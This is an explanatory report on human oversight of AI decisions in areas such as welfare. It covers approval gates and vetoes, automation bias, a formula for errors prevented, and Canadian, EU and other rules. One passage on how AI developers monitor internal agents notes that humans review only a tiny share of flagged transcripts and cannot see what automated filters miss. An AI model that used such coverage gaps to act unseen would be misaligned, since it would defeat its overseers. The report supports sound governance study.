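# Human oversight points in AI decisions: where people step in, what they see, and whether it reduces harm

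## What an oversight point is and how it can prevent harm

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or shape important decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or which treatment a patient gets. Many promise that a person stays in charge, which is usually called human oversight. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it for high-risk systems. The promise is vague on its own, because it could mean that a caseworker reads each file before a decision takes effect or that a manager looks at a chart once a month.

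An oversight point is a defined place in a decision process where a named person, the reviewer, must or may check, change or stop what the AI does. A reviewer overrides the AI by rejecting or changing its output. The override is wrongful if the output was correct.

### A running example

Suppose a welfare department uses an AI to check claimants' records, and the AI recommends stopping a payment when the records suggest that someone no longer qualifies. Sometimes the recommendation is wrong. For example, the AI might mistake a one-off tax refund for a new salary.

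An oversight point exists here if, before any stop takes effect, a caseworker in the entitlement team has to compare the AI's evidence with the claimant's own statement and then either confirm or cancel the stop. A policy that "staff remain involved" does not create one, because it doesn't specify where staff step in, who does so, or what power they have.

The department is invented, but similar systems exist. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the British welfare ministry is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the US states that have paid for AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. Unlike these systems, the invented one recommends an outcome as well as a closer look.

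### Approving, watching and reviewing in bulk

The department could place its caseworker in several positions. She could approve each decision, so that no payment stops until she signs. She could watch decisions as they go through, so that payments stop on Friday unless she cancels the stop. Or she could review last month's stops in bulk, look for patterns and ask for changes to the system. People in the field often call these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does.

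*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an approval requirement as a gate and a power of veto as a switch. If a caseworker must approve each AI decision to stop a payment, every payment continues while she is off sick. If she can only veto those decisions, every payment the AI decides to stop during her absence will stop, including the ones it is wrong about.

For Baum and Laux, whether a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect matters more than how long after the decision the review happens. If the department holds a week's stops until a caseworker has reviewed them, she can still prevent harm to any claimant in the batch. A review of last month's stops, which have already taken effect, can only change how the system treats people in future, unless the department also reopens the old cases.

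*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of delayed review. For three months, eight university tutors checked chat logs from an AI learning assistant used by 159 students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, so it was added to the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference, even with a redesigned interface. The study was small and the work was low-stakes, but welfare office reviewers would face the same problem if they sent comments to a software team and never heard back.

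Individual approval gives the most control but is the slowest option, and it tends to turn into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Bulk review can handle high volumes but reveals harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends combining them according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Baum and Laux argue that a routine sign-off is not oversight at all, and that a person who clicks "approve" on everything has become a component of the process. Most organisations use the word more loosely. An oversight point can be a gate that decisions must pass through or a switch that lets a person intervene, but neither guarantees a real check.

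### How to tell whether oversight works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also provide a template for documenting oversight arrangements.

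A signature on every file would pass this test only if it meant that fewer claimants wrongly lost their money, or that they lost it for a shorter time. The test also helps avoid mistaking people's comfort with a system for evidence that it is safe. *Human oversight of AI*, a popular psychology article in In-Mind, points to strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risk. An ineffective reviewer can therefore make people trust a system more without making it safer.

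Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before.

In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should pass a claim to an operator when income records conflict with the declared income. This works only if the system detects the problem. The EDPS warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for deferring may carry on even when its uncertainty is high. If the AI misclassifies a tax refund as salary with high confidence, nothing triggers a handover.

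Error detection means a person notices an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. This can work on mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, provided the error is detectable, the reviewer can spot it and the available remedy helps. Most promises organisations make about human review depend on error detection.

Joint performance, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is a higher standard. The reviewer must override enough wrong outputs, and leave enough right ones alone, that person and AI together do better than either would alone, which is rare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, where g is the difference in standard deviations). But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself,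 the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

These averages cover very different tasks, many of them unlike the review of a welfare decision, and the second is based on 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that adding a person improves on the AI. An oversight point can also be useful without synergy. If the department will use the AI anyway, the relevant comparison is with the AI unreviewed, and a caseworker with AI may improve on that even when an excellent caseworker alone would do better than both.

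### Automation bias

The best-known obstacle to error detection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, based on research in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In the welfare office, a caseworker might confirm that benefits should stop because of the tax refund, even though a bank statement in the same file explains the deposit.

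Even careful staff can start approving recommendations without checking them closely. If 96 in 100 recommendations are right, a caseworker who has agreed all morning has nearly always been correct, and has had little reason to look harder at the next file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also describes anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

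Whether people correct an AI also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a similar concern about Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. The caseworker formally has the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that disagreeing with Avola may mean writing a justification, under time pressure, for quality assurance staff to check. This concern fits the experimental result, but it is about how the tool might operate and is not a measurement of what caseworkers did.

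Agreement with the AI alone does not prove bias, because the AI may have been right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a cleaner measure from earlier research, which counts the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to a wrong machine output. This requires a record of the first judgement, which many offices do not keep. An override log can provide a cruder warning sign, since an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing", according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

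### The chain from error to prevention

Spotting the error is only one step. The wrong decision first has to reach a reviewer, and after the reviewer overturns it the correction has to arrive in time to help. This gives a simple formula:

**Errors prevented = E × q × d × u**

Here E is the number of errors the AI makes, and q is the share of those errors that reach a reviewer. The catch rate, d, is the share of errors reaching reviewers that they notice and overturn, and u is the share of overturned errors that the organisation corrects in time. Later sections discuss each of these steps in turn.

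Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions to stop a payment and 400 of them are wrong. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Link in the chain | Share | Errors remaining in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes a wrong decision (E) | – | 400 |
| The decision reaches a reviewer (q) | 0.5 | 200 |
| The reviewer notices and overturns it (d) | 0.36 | 72 |
| The correction arrives in time (u) | 0.75 | 54 |

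The department prevents 54 of 400 wrongful stops, or 13.5%. Even if reviewers caught every error they saw, it would prevent only 150. The other 250 claimants would still wrongly lose money because their cases never reached a person or the correction came too late.

The share that reaches a person can be far smaller than one half. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI developers supervise the AI agents they use internally, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human reviewers see about 0.0001% of the activity or less. This figure is not a value for q, because it measures the share of activity reviewed rather than the share of errors. If the automated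 filters are good at picking out the worst cases, the share of serious errors that reach a person could be much higher. The protection would then depend on the filters, and reviewers who see only what the filters select cannot tell what they missed.

The catch rate and the final correction depend on the reviewer's situation as well as her skill. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. Two cases from the EDPS show how these conditions can fail in welfare administration even when a process formally includes a human reviewer. Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little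 training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically matched income data to reclaim money from welfare recipients, many employees processed debt notices without proper review while management set volume targets.

The links also affect one another. Sending more cases to the same caseworkers raises q but leaves them less time for each file, which may lower d. A department that doubles its referrals may therefore prevent fewer than twice as many errors.

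### The errors that reviewers add

So far the example has counted only the errors that caseworkers correct, but they will also overturn some correct decisions. Suppose they receive 1,800 correct stops along with the 200 wrong ones, and overturn 2% of the correct ones. That adds 36 errors and, if all errors do equal harm, reduces the net gain from 54 to 18.

Even a wrongful override rate of 2% matters, because it applies to the AI's correct outputs, which far outnumber its wrong ones. At 3%, the gain would disappear. In-Mind's article uses the hypothetical example of a medical AI that is right for 90% of patients and doctors who are right for 80% to examine how often the doctors could tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones. Among 100 patients, the AI would be right about 90 and wrong about ten. If a doctor corrected five of the wrong outputs but also overrode five of the right ones with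 wrong decisions, there would be no net benefit.

Reviewing every decision can cause more errors than it prevents. If the welfare caseworkers reviewed all 10,000 stops with the same rates of success and failure, they would prevent 108 errors and add 192, a net increase of 84.

Equal harm is a strong assumption, though. A wrongful stop may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful override means the department keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies. If a wrongful stop does at least about three times as much harm as a wrongful override, reviewing all 10,000 cases results in less harm than reviewing the selected 2,000. This assumes that the caseworkers stay as accurate with five times as many files to read.

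## What laws and government rules require

Canada's federal government was early to adopt a binding rule on when a person must take part in an automated decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and applies to most federal departments. It sorts automated decision systems into four impact levels by how much harm a decision could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse.

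### Canada's impact levels

The table's level descriptions and human-involvement rules come from the 2023 text of the directive, and its score bands come from the questionnaire that departments must complete.

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Score | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | As for level I |
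| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | Specific human intervention points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | As for level III |

The current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, including one on whether the effects of the decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and one on how long they could last. Others cover rights, health, income, the algorithm and the data. The score as a percentage of the maximum risk score determines the impact level.

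Reversibility counts for less in the total score than the level descriptions suggest. All the questions in the impact area together carry 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no risk points elsewhere would therefore be placed in level II, where no person has to take part in individual decisions. Few real systems would score nothing elsewhere, but this still gives reason to doubt that the levels reflect how reversible decisions really are. A later section examines that question.

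Good answers on mitigation can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the invented welfare department's system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in level III. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. One mitigation question is whether the department has a process for logging overrides, so having one can help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision. The department must complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built.

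At level III, a caseworker would have to make the final decision to stop payments, an arrangement Baum and Laux call a gate. The welfare department could not let the AI stop payments subject to a caseworker's veto. But the directive's 2023 text does not define an "intervention point" or set a minimum time or evidence for the check, so a caseworker who confirmed each stop in ten seconds might satisfy the wording. The training requirements are more detailed. Level III requires staff to complete courses, and level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify attendance. A department's deputy head must approve a level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board must approve one at level IV.

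Government rules on automated decisions can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers a tool that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The directive also covers simple rule-based software if it replaces or assists judgement. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems, or systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified.

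### The 2025 amendment

The government replaced the 2023 text of the directive with a revised version on 24 June 2025. The impact levels remain, and according to the current questionnaire page, higher levels still require more human involvement. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, gives the same rule for the two highest levels, although it cites the 2023 version.

Seven months before the revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. Departments would also have to make recourse, meaning the ways a client can challenge a decision, "timely, effective, and easy to access". At levels III and IV, humans would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and would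 be able to override it.

It is unclear whether the proposals on overrides and recourse became binding. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the 2025 amendment as more transparency, stronger senior accountability, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies, and mentions neither overrides nor recourse. Other parts of the package seem to have been adopted. The questionnaire page now refers to a second reporting clause, 6.5.2, which was in the 2024 draft but not the 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* places expert review in clause 6.3.7, up from 6.3.5 in the 2023 text, so new clauses must have been added before it. One of them could be a duty to document overrides, but the numbering alone is not enough to confirm this.

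Departments earn credit on a mitigation question for keeping an override log, but a duty to document overrides and act on them would require every department with a covered system to look for recurring mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses oversight through product design. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The invented welfare system would clearly fall into this category.

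Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

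Paragraph 4 describes what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
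- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

In the welfare office, under clause (a), the caseworker would know that the AI sometimes misclassifies one-off deposits as salaries. Under clause (c), she would understand what a "92% match" on a claimant's file means. Clause (d) lets her cancel the stop or reverse one that has already gone through, though reversing it doesn't undo a missed rent payment. Under clause (e), someone must be able to halt the whole system if it starts misreading every tax refund in the country.

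Clause (b) is weaker than the others because it only requires the provider to enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias, and an overseer who is aware of the bias can still have it.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 prescribes a particular check. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. For every other high-risk use, Article 14 leaves open whether a person must approve a decision before it takes effect or only be able to intervene and stop the system.

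The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Together the two articles cover most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Neither article sets a measure of whether overseers find errors, such as the share they catch.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's resolution of 16 June 2026 on the amending law, known as the digital omnibus on AI, gives the new dates (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as benefits, recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts. Until December 2027, the oversight duties of a welfare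 department in the EU come mainly from data protection law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a decision to stop their benefits.

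Article 22 allows three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A welfare department would more likely rely on a national law, which would have to supply the safeguards.

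The prohibition on "solely" automated decisions does not apply if a caseworker takes a meaningful part before the decision is made. If the AI decides alone under an exception, a person may have to intervene afterwards when the claimant asks.

Article 22 does not specify how much human involvement is enough. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the rule through token involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority added more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance asks assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A caseworker who saw only the AI's estimate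 of a claimant's salary, and not the bank statement that explained the deposit, would fail this test even if she read the estimate carefully.

Courts have also examined whether formal human sign-offs have a real effect on decisions. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan, even if an employee of the lender is involved at the end of the process. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to staff who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part was little more than a symbolic act.

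Article 22 has a single threshold, while Canada's directive has four levels. An EDPS checklist (2026) is closer to the Canadian approach. It recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere.

### Competence, information and authority in four other systems

The European guidelines test three things about a reviewer: competence, information and authority to change the result. Rules elsewhere cover these unevenly.

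| Rules | Competence | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Draft guidance: understands the basis of the output | No list of required evidence in the statute | Draft guidance: has real authority and can override |
| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and any other relevant information | Can make or change the decision |
| US federal agencies | Has enough training to interpret and act on the output | No specified evidence beyond the output | Oversight must allow intervention, but no express power for each reviewer |
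| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | No test in the Act | No test in the Act | Human supervision required, but no express power to override |

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that organisations may now, by default, make significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and challenge it, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

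A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined and lets a government minister clarify it later. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), partly clarifies the term in draft guidance updated in March 2026, including ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the ICO's standard as requiring human decision-makers to have real authority, understand the basis for the output, and be able to challenge or override it. Guidance is easier to change than a statute, and courts do not have to follow it.

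California's privacy regulations are the most exact of the four. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets all three tests in the table, including the duty to analyse information beyond the AI's output. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state welfare office.

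For US federal agencies, the main document is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, include a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Each agency has considerable discretion over what oversight is suitable. People affected should have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

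South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in public bodies' decisions about eligibility for services. The act requires human management and supervision of high-impact systems, along with risk management, user protection and records. The country's privacy law lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then set the decision aside or have a person process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. This right does not cover some automated decisions by administrative agencies.

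Under the GDPR, the UK Act, California's regulations and South Korea's privacy law, important protections apply only if no person is sufficiently involved in the decision, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a reviewer. If that reviewer approves everything, the person affected gets neither an effective check nor the rights that would have come with full automation. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the UK reforms create an incentive for this kind of token involvement. Canada's directive and the EU AI Act largely avoid the problem because they also cover systems that only advise a human.

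Of the three tests, authority is probably the easiest to satisfy on paper. Poland's employment advisers had that authority, but some managers discouraged overrides. Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of the EDPS's advice includes the condition that operators can act independently "without fear of repercussions". None of the four systems in the table makes that an explicit test of human involvement.

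### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks better definitions would not solve the problem. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on the assumption that people can judge an algorithm's output well enough to correct its mistakes, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

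Green draws on research in which people followed bad algorithmic advice, overrode good advice and struggled to tell the two apart. Explanations of the output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust it more. If this is right, a caseworker with full authority to cancel a stop and every relevant document in front of her may still be a poor safeguard.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms and shift responsibility away from the institutions that chose them. A legislator who would never let an unreliable system stop people's benefits may accept it once a caseworker's signature makes it look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker, who had little say over the system's design or how many files she had to process.

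In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score when sentencing, although the defendant could not examine how the software calculated it. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. Whether judges could recognise a wrong score was a separate, empirical question.

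The charge of false reassurance is the less secure of the two arguments because it depends on oversight being ineffective. If reviewers catch most errors, people have good reason to feel reassured. The finding that people often fail at oversight also doesn't show that failure is inevitable. Many of the people in these studies had little time, poor information or no practice, all of which an organisation can change. Green's evidence is strongest against laws that require a person's presence on the assumption that it will help.

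His alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the main check from individual decisions to the choice to adopt the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

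Canada already has parts of such a process. Departments must publish the impact assessment, and for systems at level II or above, they must have outside experts review the system before launch. But the department selects the experts and may pay them, and under the peer review guide, they are not expected to reproduce the system's results. The guide's list of suggested documents includes a description of the points of human intervention, but no measurement of how often people at those points catch mistakes, which is the evidence Green would demand.

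### Laux's replies

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, a legal scholar who works on the AI Act, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and compares them with public officials. Democracies limit officials' terms, make them give reasons, divide their powers and let courts review what they do, because they do not assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux proposes six principles that would apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI.

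In the welfare office, this could mean rotating caseworkers out of reviewing before agreement becomes a habit, having two of them decide the most serious cases, and recording reasons that someone outside the team can examine. The law firm DLA Piper similarly suggests a second reviewer or escalation to senior management for high-stakes decisions. It also recommends that organisations analyse their overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system.

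These measures directly address Green's point about blame, because they make the organisation responsible for checking its own reviewers. They address his point about ability less well, because two caseworkers who see the same misleading summary may make the same mistake, and an outside examiner can only correct errors that leave some trace in the file. Laux's principles are also design proposals rather than results from offices that have tried them.

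In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the deployer's workload, incentives and procedures. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen but can't give caseworkers more time for each file. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular wrong decision, since a person's agreement with the AI is not enough to prove it. They suggest that the technical standards detailing the Act's requirements should refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold deployers accountable as well as providers.

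Laux is fairly close to Green here, since both want research evidence to decide what counts as oversight. They differ more on what to do while that evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the welfare department could not rely on its caseworkers as a safeguard until it had shown that they catch mistaken stops. Laux would let the department use them from the start, on the assumption that they will sometimes fail and that someone else must be able to notice.

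## Mapping a decision process to find where a person is needed

Canada's impact levels determine whether a system needs human intervention points, but not where in the process to put them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves this open too. An organisation can work it out by mapping its process in four stages:

1. List every step, from the first piece of data to the effect on a person's life.
2. Note what the AI does at each step.
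3. Write down what could go wrong there, who would suffer and how soon.
4. Decide whether a person should check before the step, during it, after it or not at all.

### The steps behind a stopped payment

Suppose the invented welfare department pays claimants every second Friday, and starts checking their records on the Monday of the week before.

| Step | What the AI does | Possible error | Who bears it, and how soon | When to involve a person |
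|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Monday: import tax and bank records | Nothing | Another person's income ends up on the file | Claimant, in 11 days | After the import, before the AI uses the records |
| Week 1, Monday: classify deposits | Labels each deposit | The AI labels a tax refund as salary | Claimant, in 11 days | After, together with the recommendation |
| Week 1, Tuesday: ask claimants about new income | Writes and sends messages | Messages go to old addresses | Claimants, who lose the chance to explain within a week | During, while messages are going out |
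| Week 2, Monday: recommend stopping or continuing | Makes the recommendation | A wrong stop, or a missed one | Claimant, in four days; taxpayers, over months, if the AI misses a stop | After, before the stop takes effect |
| Week 2, Wednesday, 6 p.m.: send the payment file to the bank | Nothing | The file leaves out someone whose stop a caseworker cancelled | Claimant, in two days | Not at all; software can compare the lists |
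| Week 2, Friday: payday | Nothing | The claimant gets no money | Claimant, immediately | After, to repair the harm |

Checking before a step makes sense when bad input would affect many cases at once. If a data officer finds mismatched records before the AI uses them, she can hold the whole run. A check during a step works if the step takes a while and someone can halt it partway. For example, if a fifth of the messages bounce in the first hour, a contact officer can pause the rest.

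A check after a step works if a person can judge the output before it takes effect. The AI's mistake about the tax refund harms nobody until the department sends the payment file nine days later, so a caseworker who catches it before then prevents any loss to the claimant.

### Three layers of oversight

Some faults only show up across many cases. A caseworker who reads 30 files a week may never notice that the AI misreads refunds from one particular bank. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe oversight as several layers around the work itself. The work is the task layer, which consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules. In the oversight layers, people monitor the task, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene. There are at least three of these layers:

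- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs. The overseer can halt, change or override one before it does harm, as a caseworker does when she cancels a wrong stop.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with results over days or weeks. An analyst who spots the problem with one bank's refunds could have the AI retrained or change how caseworkers use it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might order changes after complaints suggest that the system treats disabled claimants unlawfully.

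The layers describe roles, so one person can work in more than one layer. The layers also depend on each other. The caseworker cannot retrain the AI, and the analyst may never open an individual bank statement. If the caseworker has cancelled five stops over tax refunds this week, she needs to tell the analyst.

### Filling in the template for a hiring system

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues has fields for each part of the task layer and for how the people in each oversight layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In one worked example, a company has job applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to interview in person.

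The transcription module makes more errors when the sound is poor, and even more when the applicant also speaks English as a second language. An applicant may therefore get a low score for an answer that the module transcribed incorrectly.

The main danger listed in the template's risk assessment is that transcription errors make the scores unsuitable for certain applicants. The hiring manager has a tool that warns her about poor sound and high word error rates. A technician watches a dashboard for shifts in scores between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer examines reported problems to judge whether they are fairness issues. All three decide what to do based on their training, duties and discretion. The hiring manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. The technician and the compliance officer can warn the others or stop the scoring module.

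The entry on decisions is the weakest part of this example. It gives no word error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. The manager is also responsible for completing the hiring quickly. Both the technician and the compliance officer may stop the module, so each could wait for the other to act. Gaube and colleagues report that filling in the template exposed a similar problem, where responsibility was spread across two designated overseers.

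The template also has no field for undoing an outcome. If the technician discovers in May that the module has been marking down non-native speakers since January, the completed example doesn't specify who should reconsider the applicants the company has already rejected.

Gaube and colleagues also filled in the template for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it revealed risks they might have overlooked, but they did not test whether using it reduced errors.

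Some evidence suggests that overseers need clearly defined tasks. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of their main requests was a clear understanding of their role and tasks.

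### Critical control points in food safety

Food producers use a similar mapping method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, describes it in detail. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Food safety and HACCP* defines a critical control point as a point, step or procedure where the producer must apply a control to prevent or eliminate a hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level.

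Each critical control point has a limit, a monitoring method and a corrective action. When a factory cooks soup, the limit might be a minimum temperature for a minimum time, and staff monitor it with a thermometer. If the temperature falls too low, they set the batch aside, cook it again or destroy it, and look for the cause. Someone other than the person responsible for monitoring then verifies that these measures work.

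To find the critical control points, the producer asks, for each serious hazard, whether a control exists at a given step and, if so, whether a later step will deal with the hazard anyway. If a later step will, that step is the critical control point. If no step can control the hazard, the producer must change the product or the process.

The welfare department can use the same questions. If nobody could tell from the file whether a deposit was a gift or wages, adding a caseworker would not help. The department should either collect better evidence or stop using the AI to judge such deposits.

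Limits are harder to transfer, because no instrument measures a caseworker's attention the way a thermometer measures heat. The department can set limits on her working conditions, such as at least ten minutes per file and a bank statement for every disputed deposit. But the Codex also requires evidence that a limit controls the hazard. Laboratories can get this evidence for heat by measuring how it kills bacteria. The department would have to test whether ten minutes with a file is enough to find a mistake, by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and checking whether reviewers catch them.

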